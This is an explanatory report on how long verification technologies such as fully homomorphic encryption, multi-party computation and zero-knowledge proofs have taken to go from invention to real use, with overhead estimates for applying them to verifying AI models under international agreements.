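# How long verification technologies take to go from invention to deployable use

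## The five technologies and the milestones used to date them

Verification technologies let one party check a claim about another party's computing, ideally without seeing its secrets. They matter for AI governance because the computing is usually confidential. A company treats the weights of a large AI model (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) as a trade secret, and a government may treat them as a military secret. A regulator, customer or rival state therefore has to check whether the company kept a promise without being allowed to inspect the computation directly.

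Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a party has accurately described the computing it declares, for example that a particular model produced particular outputs or that a safety test gave the reported score. It also has to confirm that no large data centre is doing anything undeclared. They want methods that work even when states are trying to hide a violation, and they report that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon.

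Five technologies have existed long enough for their development times to help estimate when the high-tech methods could take over. Fully homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs are branches of cryptography. Trusted execution environments are a hardware feature, and formal verification is mathematical proof about software.

### Computing on data that nobody may read

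Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. When the owner decrypts the result, it matches what the same computation would have given on the plain data, according to *Homomorphic encryption (HE)*, a guide from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. Suppose Ana wants a server to add 20 and 30 without learning either number. She disguises each by adding a secret number and keeping the last two digits, so 20 plus 57 becomes 77 and 30 plus 68 becomes 98. The server adds 77 and 98 to get 175 and keeps the last two digits, 75. Ana subtracts her two secrets, which total 125, and gets minus 50, which is 50 on a scale that wraps around at 100. This toy scheme can only add, so it is "partial" in the ICO's terms. A fully homomorphic scheme can handle any number of additions and multiplications, which a programmer can combine into any computation, including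 a neural network.

Secure multi-party computation lets several people compute a result from their combined data while each keeps their own data private. For example, three colleagues who earn 50, 40 and 60 thousand can find their average salary this way. Each splits their salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. If 50 becomes 12, 71 and −33, 40 becomes 25, −5 and 20, and 60 becomes −10, 30 and 40, the first colleague holds the first number from each split, the second holds the second, and the third holds the third. Each announces the total of the numbers they hold, which are 27, 96 and 27. These add up to 150, so the average is 50, and nobody has seen anyone else's salary. NIST's *Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography*, a project page of the US standards institute, mentions a bill in Congress that would use the technique to work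 out what a college degree is worth to its holder, using records that several institutions hold and cannot simply release.

An AI verifier might want to use either technique to test a model. An inspector checking whether a model can help design a weapon will not want to hand over the questions, and the developer will not want to hand over the model. In a multi-party computation, the developer enters the weights, the inspector enters the questions, and only the score is revealed. With homomorphic encryption, the inspector could send encrypted questions, and the developer could run the model on them without being able to read them.

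Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation mainly protect confidentiality rather than detect cheating. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the costs of cryptographic proof, exclude both because work on using models privately with these techniques addresses confidentiality, not verifiability. If the encryption scheme allows multiplication, a server holding Ana's encrypted numbers can multiply them when she asked for a sum, and she will decrypt a well-formed but wrong answer. Stronger forms of multi-party computation do guarantee that the parties ran the agreed function, but a developer can still supply a tamer model than the one it sells. These techniques help verification by allowing checks on data that the checker is not allowed to see. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, makes a similar distinction, using zero-knowledge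 proofs for claims about a model and multi-party computation and secure hardware for confidential use of one. The two roles can overlap, however, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses the privacy techniques themselves to build checks on a model's answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the textbook illustration, a colour-blind man, Ben, holds two balls that look the same to him. Ana claims that one is red and one is green. Ben puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't, then Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Repeated correct answers therefore convince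 Ben that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. NIST's practical example is a digital credential that lets a person prove they are old enough to vote without showing a date of birth. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review adds the examples of a buyer proving that they have sufficient funds and countries jointly keeping count of tactical nuclear warheads.

Proving that a large computation ran correctly takes more steps, which Xia and colleagues describe. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights that prevents it from changing them later. It then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. Many of these equations set a very large sum equal to a given value, and a procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier test such an equation without adding up the terms. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n short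 rounds, so a billion terms need about thirty. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge that a cheating prover will almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs. In many of these systems, checking the finished proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes much more computation.

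The technology is attractive for AI verification because customers of a hosted model cannot currently check how the provider runs it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists some of the ways a provider can save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, a coarser number format, or a reduced reasoning budget. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that outside evaluators likewise do not know whether the model they tested is the one the public gets. FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic and academic partners, proves which model wrote a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says such proofs could help verify, among other things, compliance with AI pacing requirements, which are rules on how fast developers may advance. Governance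 proposals also ask for proof of training, which is evidence that a model came from a declared training run. All of these proofs cover only declared computing, so even a flawless proof about one data centre does not show what is running in another.

### Trusted execution environments and formal verification

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off area inside a processor. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can reach the code and data in it. Chip makers build these areas into ordinary processors and, increasingly, into AI chips such as Nvidia's H100. For example, a hospital that rents a cloud server to analyse patient records first requests an attestation from the chip, which is a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software it is running. The hospital compares the software's fingerprint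 with the one it expects, checks the signature against the chip maker's key, and only then releases the key that decrypts the records.

In Ansari's examples, a regulator could use the same exchange to learn that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result, that it left a prohibited dataset out of training, or that a training run stayed below a limit on computing. The slowdown is much smaller than with cryptographic proof, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer. According to Song, attestation moves the trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing and power use). Rival states may find that trust hard to give, because the vendor is based in a particular country.

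Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, and having a computer check the proof. Testing checks only a sample of inputs. For example, a program that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test, but a proof needs only two cases. If the left number is at least as large as the right, the program returns the left, and otherwise it returns the right. A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is incomplete. If the specification requires only that the result be no smaller than either input, a program that always returns the largest number the machine can hold will pass. The specification must also require the result to equal one of the inputs.

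An AI verifier would want this mostly for its own tools. An inspectorate that relies on a checking program or a monitoring chip has to assume that a cheating party will look for bugs in it. FlashProve's developers used Lean, software in which mathematicians and programmers write proofs for a machine to check, to show that their reference verifier accepts only statements that their security theorem covers. They also wrote a faster verifier in C++ for everyday use, and it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Pogorelec also reports Anthropic's caveat that the paper, the Lean text and the running code are three versions of one system and may not match, so somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand. This is the same specification problem as with the two numbers, on a much larger scale.

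### Six milestones

A lag here is the number of years between two named milestones. Both need to be named because "invented" and "in use" can each refer to several events decades apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends similar discipline to organisations considering advanced cryptography, telling them to start with "a clear articulation of the problem", advice that Schneier (2025) singles out for praise in *NCSC Guidance on “Advanced Cryptography”*.

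| Milestone | The event that counts |
|---|---|
| Problem posed | Someone states the task precisely enough for others to tell whether a method solves it |
| First construction | Someone publishes the first method that does the job in principle, at any cost |
| First working code | A program or device carries out the method from start to finish, however slowly |
| First real use | People rely on it with real data and real stakes, outside a demonstration |
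| Routine use | Ordinary products or services include it, and run without the inventors' help |
| Use between rivals | Parties, including states, rely on it although each would gain by cheating and has the means to try |

The milestones usually occur in this order, but they do not have to. A hardware product, for example, can reach customers soon after the first complete design. The distinctions between milestones matter in borderline cases such as FlashProve. It runs on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, and its code is public, so it counts as working code. It does not count as real use because it is still a prototype.

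Routine use and use between rivals are the easiest milestones to confuse, and confusing them makes a technology look more ready than it is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models after training. Fifteen of them rely on commercial technology already in production, but none is rated adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. Similarly, cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who share machines, but Ansari's paper on hardware finds a substantial though narrowing gap between that and a version that would withstand a state with physical access to the chip. Technology for use between rivals need not be perfect. Ansari argues that, as in nuclear inspections, devices that show afterwards that someone interfered (tamper-evident) are preferable to devices that stop the interference from succeeding (tamper-proof).

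Readiness ratings can also make it unclear which milestone a technology has reached. Ansari uses the label "currently deployable" in both papers and says the two scales are identical. But the label includes functional prototypes in the April paper on hardware, while in the September paper it requires production use at a major provider. Those two milestones could be one year or twenty years apart, depending on the technology.

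### Where to start the clock

The measured time from invention to use for zero-knowledge proofs depends heavily on the starting point. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined them in 1985. The Pinocchio system made general proofs about computations nearly practical in 2013, and Zcash, a digital currency that uses such proofs to hide payment details, launched in 2016.

- From the 1985 definition to the 2016 currency, the lag is 31 years.
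- From the nearly practical system of 2013 to the same currency, the lag is three years.

Both figures are correct, but nobody could have identified the 2013 system as the right starting point for the three-year figure until something had come of it. That figure is tempting for forecasters because it seems to leave out the decades of pure theory and measure only the engineering.

Measuring the lag from the last breakthrough before first use gives a short figure whatever the true pace, because almost any technology that succeeds will have had some promising version shortly before. Suppose researchers publish a new construction every three years, ten in all, each more efficient than the last, and the first real use comes three years after the tenth. The lag is three years counted from the tenth construction, but averages sixteen and a half years over all ten. A forecaster who predicted use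 three years after each construction would have been wrong nine times out of ten, and a historian who reports a three-year lag leaves out those nine. AI has the same problem now, since FlashProve, FlashProve-Next and Sable, all systems for proving what a language model computed, date from November 2026, and no one can yet say whether any of them will be the last breakthrough before real use, as Pinocchio was in its field.

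First construction is a better starting point because people can recognise it when it appears, whatever happens afterwards. For zero-knowledge proofs, it nearly coincides with the posing of the problem, since the 1985 paper already contained such proofs for two questions in number theory. The drawback is that the 31 years include long stretches when hardly anyone wanted the product, and a technology with eager buyers may well move faster. A forecaster can openly adjust the 31-year figure for this, which is safer than hiding the adjustment in a late start date.

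### Overhead, and a rule of thumb for the time left

For several of these technologies, the main obstacle between working code and real use has been the extra compute they require. This is usually measured as overhead, the compute a task takes with the technology divided by the compute it takes without it. Xia and colleagues put the overhead of proving a single fine-tuning step, a small update to an existing model, at about a thousand. For FlashProve, which proves a model's replies, Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 per graphics processor, and about 94 under the heaviest load tested. Solberg (2026) reports 41 to 50 in *Sable*.

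These overhead figures are not directly comparable because they use different baselines. FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a fast and widely used program for serving models, while Sable's is Solberg's own serving program for a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's overhead figure also leaves out the effect of that conversion on the model's output. The converted model's first choice of next word fragment matches the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Overhead also includes memory and communication, as well as time. *Rosemary* (2026) puts the memory overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at a thousand to a hundred thousand times. Running Llama3-8B, a small language model, under this encryption can take about 112 terabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for its unencrypted weights at two bytes each. In multi-party computation, much of the overhead is traffic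 between the parties.

If the overhead falls by a steady factor every year, then after t years it equals the present overhead divided by that factor t times over. Setting this equal to the highest overhead that users would put up with, and solving for t, gives the rule:

years left = log(present overhead / tolerable overhead) / log(yearly improvement factor)

If the overhead is 72 and users would accept 2, the wait is 5.2 years when the overhead halves each year, 2.6 years when it falls fourfold a year, and nearly 14 years when it falls by a factor of only 1.3 a year. The fine-tuning step's overhead of 1,000 would take nine years to fall to 2 if it halved annually. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between current and acceptable overhead, a tenfold error in estimating what users will tolerate changes the answer by only 3.3 years when the overhead halves annually, so most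 of the uncertainty tends to come from the improvement factor.

That factor is hard to measure. Solberg finds that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and per word fragment than zkLLM, a system from 2024. Over two to three years, this is an improvement of 3.4 to 8 times a year. But zkLLM's published figures come from an older graphics processor, and a faster chip speeds up both proving and the plain computation, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so part of the gain comes from doing less work. The overhead has surely fallen more slowly than the raw comparison suggests.

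The rule assumes that the improvement factor holds steady, although cryptography tends to advance in jumps. It also assumes that the tolerable overhead is fixed, but users can often change it. For example, a provider that has to prove only one reply in a thousand, picked afterwards by someone else, adds about 7% to its computation at an overhead of 72. The rule can also underestimate the wait when the tolerable overhead is close to one and the proof comes on top of the ordinary run. If users will accept 10% extra, the computation for proving has to fall from 72 times the ordinary run to a tenth of it, a factor of 720. With annual halving that takes nine and a half years, but putting 1.1 into the formula gives six. The rule also doesn't account for hard limits such as memory. Xia and colleagues found that a fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would not fit on a 40-gigabyte processor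 but finished on an 80-gigabyte one.

The strongest assumption is that overhead is the only obstacle to deployment. Many users already accept the overhead of trusted execution environments, so the rule gives that technology a waiting time of zero, and would still do so no matter how many ways attackers found to break into the chip.

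## Fully homomorphic encryption: posed in 1978, built in 2009, still costly

Whether fully homomorphic encryption was possible remained an open question for 31 years, until 2009. In the 17 years since, it has worked but required too much computation for most uses. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos posed the question in 1978 in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*. They observed that a system holding encrypted data could do little more than store and return it, and that anything more complicated seemed to require decrypting the data first. They thought it likely that encryption functions without this limit exist, and they proposed some candidates.

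RSA, the encryption scheme that Rivest and Adleman had published with Adi Shamir in 1977, already allowed multiplication. The product of two RSA ciphertexts (encrypted messages) decrypts to the product of the two messages. The hard part was finding a secure scheme that could both add and multiply. The candidates from 1978 failed early. In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi broke all four of the schemes proposed for addition, two of them using only ciphertexts. Over the next decades cryptographers built secure schemes that could either add or multiply, but according to *History of FHE*, a timeline on the community site FHE.org, many in the field came to doubt that one scheme could do both. In 2009 Craig Gentry, then at Stanford and IBM, published one that could.

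### Noise, and how bootstrapping resets it

Gentry's scheme and its main successors hide each message under a small random error, called noise. Marten van Dijk, Gentry and two colleagues soon afterwards built a scheme that does this with whole numbers. Suppose Ana's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a bit, she takes a random multiple of 1,001, adds a small even number as noise, and adds the bit. One encryption of 1 is 57 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 57,064, and another is 83 × 1,001 + 8 + 1 = 83,092. To decrypt, she divides by 1,001 and looks at the remainder. The remainders are 7 and 9, both odd, so both bits are 1.

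A server that doesn't know the key can still add the two ciphertexts. The remainders add up to 16, which is even, so the sum decrypts to 0 (1 plus 1 is 0 in single-bit arithmetic, where the carry is dropped). If the server multiplies the ciphertexts instead, the remainders multiply to 63, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 times 1. Decryption fails if the server then multiplies that product by itself. The remainder should be 63 × 63 = 3,969, but this is larger than the key, and dividing by 1,001 leaves 966. That is even, so Ana reads 0 when the right answer is 1.

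A longer key leaves more room for noise, but each round of multiplication roughly doubles the number of digits in the noise, so the room runs out quickly. Jeremy Kun, a Google engineer who works on homomorphic encryption, describes a program that stores 3-bit messages in 32-bit numbers, which leaves 29 bits for noise. Fresh ciphertexts started with about 12 bits of noise. Each addition adds one bit and each multiplication doubles the number of bits, so the program could do one multiplication and about five additions before the noise destroyed the message.

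Gentry, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, proved that a limited scheme like this can run computations of any length if it can run its own decryption procedure with a little room to spare. The method is called bootstrapping:

1. Ana encrypts her secret key and gives the encrypted key to the server.
2. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the server runs the decryption procedure on it under encryption, using the encrypted key.
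3. Decryption strips out the old noise. Because all of this happened under encryption, the server ends up with a new ciphertext of the same message, and its only noise comes from running the decryption procedure.

Gentry's first scheme could not quite run its own decryption. He fixed this by publishing a hint about the key that made decryption simpler, which required an extra security assumption. Bootstrapping also requires assuming that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself, and systems that bootstrap still rely on that assumption.

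The server therefore has to carry out a whole decryption, with many additions and multiplications on very large numbers, before it can continue. In one of Kun's examples, a ciphertext for a single integer takes up 25 kilobytes and the special keys take up half a gigabyte. Which way an if-statement went must also stay hidden from the server, so the server has to compute every branch, and it has to run every loop to its maximum length. Kun puts the slowdown at a factor of a million or more when a processor simulates a program one logic gate at a time, at about a millisecond per gate.

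### Which improvement removed which cost

Working code came within a year of the construction. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren implemented the limited scheme but could not get bootstrapping to work, according to Gentry and Halevi's *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. Gentry and Halevi got it to work in 2010. Each bootstrapping operation refreshed a single bit and took from 30 seconds at their smallest setting to 30 minutes at their largest.

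Five later schemes account for most of the methods now in use:

| Year | Scheme | What it made cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | BGV | Controls the noise after each multiplication, so a computation of known, moderate length can do without bootstrapping |
| 2012 | BFV | Does the same job with a different encoding, which avoids some of BGV's bookkeeping |
| 2014 | FHEW | Refreshes a bit in about half a second |
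| 2016 | CKKS | Computes approximately on decimal numbers, which suits neural networks, and keeps ciphertexts compact along the way |
| 2016 | TFHE | Refreshes a bit in under a tenth of a second, and shrinks the bootstrapping key from about a gigabyte to tens of megabytes |

BGV, BFV and CKKS get much of their speed from packing, which can put thousands of numbers into a single ciphertext so that one operation acts on all of them. This greatly reduces the computing time per number, provided the user has thousands of numbers that need the same operation. FHEW and TFHE work on small ciphertexts and are better at comparisons and text processing. Ducas and Micciancio, who designed FHEW, compared its half second with about six minutes for HElib, IBM's software library. That 700-fold difference overstates the gain per value, because HElib's six minutes could refresh a ciphertext packed with many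 values, while FHEW refreshed one bit.

### Password checks, caller lookup and photo search

Microsoft used homomorphic encryption in Password Monitor, an Edge browser feature that warns users when a saved password turns up in a leak. The first test users got it in June 2020, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Edge will now let you know if your password is compromised*, and Microsoft (2021) announced the general release, with Edge 88, on 21 January 2021.

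The server's encrypted task is very small. According to Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor*, the browser first obtains a version of the username and password scrambled with a function that only the server has, then encrypts it and sends it to the server. The server checks it against a list of leaked credentials and returns an encrypted "true" or "false". To save work, the browser also reveals two bytes derived from the username, which identify the part of the list to search. With 4 billion leaked credentials, that leaves about 60,000 to compare.

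Apple followed with iOS 18 in September 2024. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* describes its Live Caller ID Lookup, which encrypts the number of an incoming call so that a server can find the matching entry in its database without learning the number. Apple uses the same technique to fetch company logos for emails and to check web addresses against parental controls.

Photo search recognises landmarks in a user's pictures with a neural network that runs on the phone, without encryption. The network turns part of the photo into a list of numbers, which the phone rounds to 8 bits each and encrypts. The server only measures how similar this list is to the lists for known landmarks in one section of its index and returns the encrypted scores. The choice of section could reveal information, so the phone mixes in fake queries and sends everything through a relay run by another company.

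First real use came 11 years after Gentry's construction if test users count, and 12 if only the general release does. Microsoft's general release also qualifies as routine use, since it put the feature into an ordinary browser. Counting from the 1978 question adds 31 years. These dates somewhat overstate how quickly fully homomorphic encryption reached use, because none of these products needs bootstrapping. Microsoft built Password Monitor on its own library, SEAL, which doesn't offer bootstrapping, and *Wally* (2024), which sets out the method behind Apple's photo search, calls the encryption "somewhat homomorphic". Both companies picked tasks with very few multiplications in a row, then trimmed those tasks further. Their products show that people rely on the 2011–12 generation of schemes for lookups, but not that anyone relies on them to run a large program.

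### DPRIVE and the Heracles chip

In 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme called DPRIVE to build a chip that would bring encrypted computing to within a factor of about 10 of unencrypted speed (DARPA, 2020). A year later DARPA (2021) estimated that encrypted computing was "about a million times slower", so the four teams it chose needed a speedup of roughly 100,000 times.

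Intel led one of the teams, with Microsoft as the partner that would test the result in its cloud services. Around 2023, midway through the project's second phase, Intel's *Encrypted Computing* stated a goal of industry adoption within five years. Intel showed the finished chip, Heracles, at a conference in February 2026, six years after DARPA launched the programme. On seven operations common in encrypted computing, Intel measured Heracles as 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. The chip has 48 gigabytes of fast memory, draws up to 176 watts and supports the BGV, BFV and CKKS encryption schemes.

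These figures compare encrypted computing on Heracles with encrypted computing on a Xeon, whereas DPRIVE's target compares encrypted computing with plain computing. If encrypted work on an ordinary processor is a million times slower than plain work, a speed-up of 1,074 to 5,547 leaves it roughly 180 to 930 times slower. Heracles would then have closed most of the gap but missed the target of a 10-fold slowdown by a factor of 18 to 93. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because DARPA's million was a round number from 2021 and software has improved since. But the seven operations are building blocks, and a complete program also spends time moving data. The gap would also be wider if the plain work ran on an AI chip, which does neural-network work much faster than a Xeon. No public result shows any of the four teams reaching the 10-fold target.

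### Neural networks and language models under encryption

*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) gives the best direct comparison for small neural networks. HEIR is Google's tool for converting ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. A three-layer network that flags credit-card fraud takes about 2 seconds on encrypted data and half a millisecond on plain data, both on one core of an ordinary processor (CPU). The encrypted version therefore takes about 4,000 times as long, and this network is small enough to need no bootstrapping. A larger network, which recommends advertisements, takes five minutes on encrypted data with a CPU and about half a second with a graphics processor (GPU). Kun compares the GPU time with 10 milliseconds for the plain version and gets an overhead of 50, but the plain version ran on the slower CPU, so a like-for-like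 figure would be higher. Kun writes that the times for some small problems "could be called reasonable if you squint".

Language models have many more layers and need bootstrapping throughout. Most researchers use Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, and measure how long it takes to read a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) and predict the next one. Themis, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 in September. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 on eight.

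Neither group gives the time for an unencrypted run, but the hardware sets a minimum. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so reading the model's 16 gigabytes of weights once takes about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes less. If an unencrypted run takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, the overhead on one H100 is a factor of 10,000 to 20,000.

Writing a reply is harder than reading a prompt, because the model has to feed each token it picks back in before it can pick the next. Under encryption the server cannot see which token it picked, so it has to process the whole vocabulary every time. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built the first system that runs this entire loop on the server, using GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. On one H100, the system takes 4,630 seconds to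 process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each token, so a reply of 100 tokens would take more than 16 hours. For Llama-3-8B, their formula gives 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token. Without encryption, each token takes about 5 milliseconds, so the encrypted run would take more than 300,000 times as long.

Some of that is avoidable. Each of Kanpak and Unat's bootstraps takes 368 milliseconds, and a GPT-2 token needs 1,072 of them, which take up 395 of the 544 seconds. You et al. bootstrap in 18.8 milliseconds on the same type of chip. If their version could be used unchanged, the time per token would fall to about 170 seconds and bootstrapping would no longer take up most of it, although the two groups use different encryption settings and the real saving could be smaller. In *MOAI* (2026), another system for Llama-3-8B, multiplying by the model's weights already takes about three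 quarters of the time for each layer, and the separately listed bootstraps take 14%.

An overhead in the thousands rules out a chat service, but perhaps not an inspection. Suppose the inspector from the first section has a secret test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each 128 tokens long. The model has to predict only one token per question, so at 94.5 seconds per question the test would take 26 hours on a single H100. With a 400-billion-parameter model such as Llama 4 Maverick, each question might take fifty times as long, or about 80 minutes, which is still feasible with a few hundred chips. But the overhead would be much higher. An unencrypted run of Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and which ones it uses depends on the input. An encrypted run could not skip the rest without revealing something about the question.

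Cheating is a bigger problem for this use than speed. Fan and colleagues, like Kanpak and Unat, assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to read the data. An inspected developer has good reason to deviate from the protocol. It could run a better-behaved model or attack the inspector's key. The notes to Apple's *Swift Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) warn that a client must never send the server any information about what it decrypted, because the server can use that information to recover the secret key. An inspector who announces a score has sent some of that information. The encrypted language models built so far are therefore not designed for use between rivals, and fully homomorphic encryption is a censored case for that milestone because it still has not reached it 17 years after the first construction.

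### Testing the eightfold trend

In the conference talk *A Decade (or So) of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Gentry (2021) showed a slide stating that homomorphic encryption "is getting faster 8 times every year", measured by bootstrapping time per bit. He credited the claim to Jung Hee Cheon, one of the inventors of CKKS.

If overhead had fallen at that rate from the factor of a million that DARPA gave in March 2021, it would have dropped below 10 by November 2026 and met DPRIVE's target without a special chip. The actual overhead for a language model reading a prompt is 10,000 to 20,000, which is an improvement of 2 to 2.25 times a year. The comparison is loose because DARPA was describing encrypted computing in general, not neural networks on GPUs. But even if the starting figure were off by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly improvement would be between 1.3 and 3.4 times.

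The slide's trend also overstated how fast overhead was falling. It combined results from ordinary processors with later ones from GPUs, and moving to a GPU is a one-time gain that also speeds up plain computing. It also measured time per bit, which counts packing many values into one ciphertext as a full speedup. Gentry and Halevi's slowest setting took 30 minutes to refresh one bit in 2010, and You and colleagues take 18.8 milliseconds to refresh up to 32,768 numbers. Per number, this is a three-billion-fold improvement, or about fourfold a year for 16 years. Without counting packing, the improvement is about twofold a year.

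In recent measurements on identical hardware, bootstrapping has nearly stopped getting faster, but running whole language models under encryption is still speeding up quickly. You et al. bootstrap in 33.5 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, against 31.6 for the earlier Cheddar library, and in 19.0 milliseconds on the newer RTX 5090, against 22.1 for Cheddar. THOR, a system from late 2024, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small model for analysing text, on an A100 chip. You et al. run THOR's method on the same kind of chip in 24.6 seconds, about 24 times faster in two years, or fivefold a year. Most of that speedup came from better use of the chip, and such gains tend to shrink once engineers have found the obvious waste.

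Twofold a year is therefore the best-supported long-run figure, with fivefold as an optimistic case and eightfold as the old trend. The formula from the first section turns these into waiting times until the overhead reaches DPRIVE's target of 10:

| Present overhead | Twofold a year | Fivefold a year | Eightfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (near the high estimate for Heracles) | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
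| 20,000 (Llama-3-8B reading a prompt) | 11.0 years | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 300,000 (Llama-3-8B writing a reply) | 14.9 years | 6.4 years | 5.0 years |

A user who can tolerate an overhead of 1,000 instead of 10 would wait 6.6 fewer years in the twofold column. Special chips could also shorten the wait, but only by a fixed amount. A chip that ran encrypted models 30 times faster than an H100 would shorten it by about five years at a twofold improvement per year, but someone would first have to turn the conference demonstration into a product.

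## Secure multi-party computation: two decades to a sugar beet auction

Secure multi-party computation took 21 years to get from its first general construction, in 1987, to its first large real use, an auction of sugar beet contracts in Denmark in January 2008. Andrew Yao had already posed the problem in *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), where he asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. He then extended the problem to any number of people computing any function of their private numbers, and stated theorems that protocols for it exist. He spelled out a protocol only for the millionaires, and it needs a separate number for every possible fortune. That means ten numbers for fortunes of 1 to 10 million in whole millions, but about ten million numbers if the fortunes are given to the nearest dollar.

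In 1986 Yao presented a method for two people to carry out any computation together. One turns the function into a circuit of logic gates and encrypts every gate, and the other works through the circuit without learning the values inside it. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended the idea to any number of people in 1987, and *Secure Computation* (Micali and Rogaway, 1991) traces the field to that paper and two by Yao. The 1987 method is the best candidate for the first construction because it covers any function and any number of people. In 1988 two groups showed how to do the same with secret sharing, the approach behind the Danish auction. Ivan Damgård, a member of one of those groups, helped design the auction twenty years later.

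General software arrived with *Fairplay* (Malkhi, Nisan and colleagues, 2004), a system that takes a function written in a simple programming language, turns it into a circuit and runs Yao's method on it between two computers. It solved the millionaires' problem in about four seconds over a long-distance connection. Malkhi and colleagues noted that people still rarely used such techniques in practice. Around the same time, another group built a confidential version of a survey of computer science departments, but nobody ran it on real data.

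### Adding and multiplying shares

The salary example in the first section split each number into three parts that add up to it. The auction used a different method, published by Adi Shamir in 1979, in which any two of three servers can together recover a number, but one server's share reveals nothing about it.

Suppose one farmer wants to buy 5 tons and another wants 7. The first farmer's computer draws a straight line that starts at height 5 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 3. It sends the heights after one, two and three steps to the three servers, so their shares are 8, 11 and 14. The second farmer's line starts at 7 and rises by 2, which gives 9, 11 and 13. Each server adds its two shares without contacting the others, and the sums are 17, 22 and 27. Those numbers lie on a line that rises by 5 and starts at 12, the total demand. A single share fits lines with many starting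 points. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, so even the size of a share reveals nothing about the starting point.

Multiplication is harder. If each server multiplies its two shares, the results are 72, 121 and 182. They lie on a curve that does start at the right answer, 35, and the servers could find it as 3 × 72 − 3 × 121 + 182. But a curve takes three points to pin down instead of two, and after another multiplication three servers would no longer have enough points. They have to get back to a straight line first:

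1. Each server hides its product behind a new random line and sends the other two their shares. If the new lines rise by 1, 2 and 4, the first server ends up holding 73, 123 and 186, the second 74, 125 and 190, and the third 75, 127 and 194.
2. Each server applies the same formula (three times the first number, minus three times the second, plus the third) to what it now holds. They get 36, 37 and 38, which lie on a straight line starting at 35.

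Every multiplication requires each server to send a message to each of the others. Servers can send the messages for many independent multiplications together, but 1,000 multiplications that each depend on the previous result take 1,000 rounds. If each round takes 50 milliseconds, that's 50 seconds of waiting, however fast the computers are. Comparing two numbers takes more rounds than multiplying them, because the servers have to work on individual bits. The auction's designers got a comparison of 32-bit numbers down to fewer than ten rounds, whereas an earlier method needed more than 100.

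### The auction

Several thousand Danish farmers held contracts to deliver sugar beets to Danisco, the country's only sugar producer. After the EU sharply cut its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move to farms where growing beets was still profitable. This required a national auction, in which each farmer would state how much they would buy or sell at each possible price, and an auctioneer would find the price at which supply met demand.

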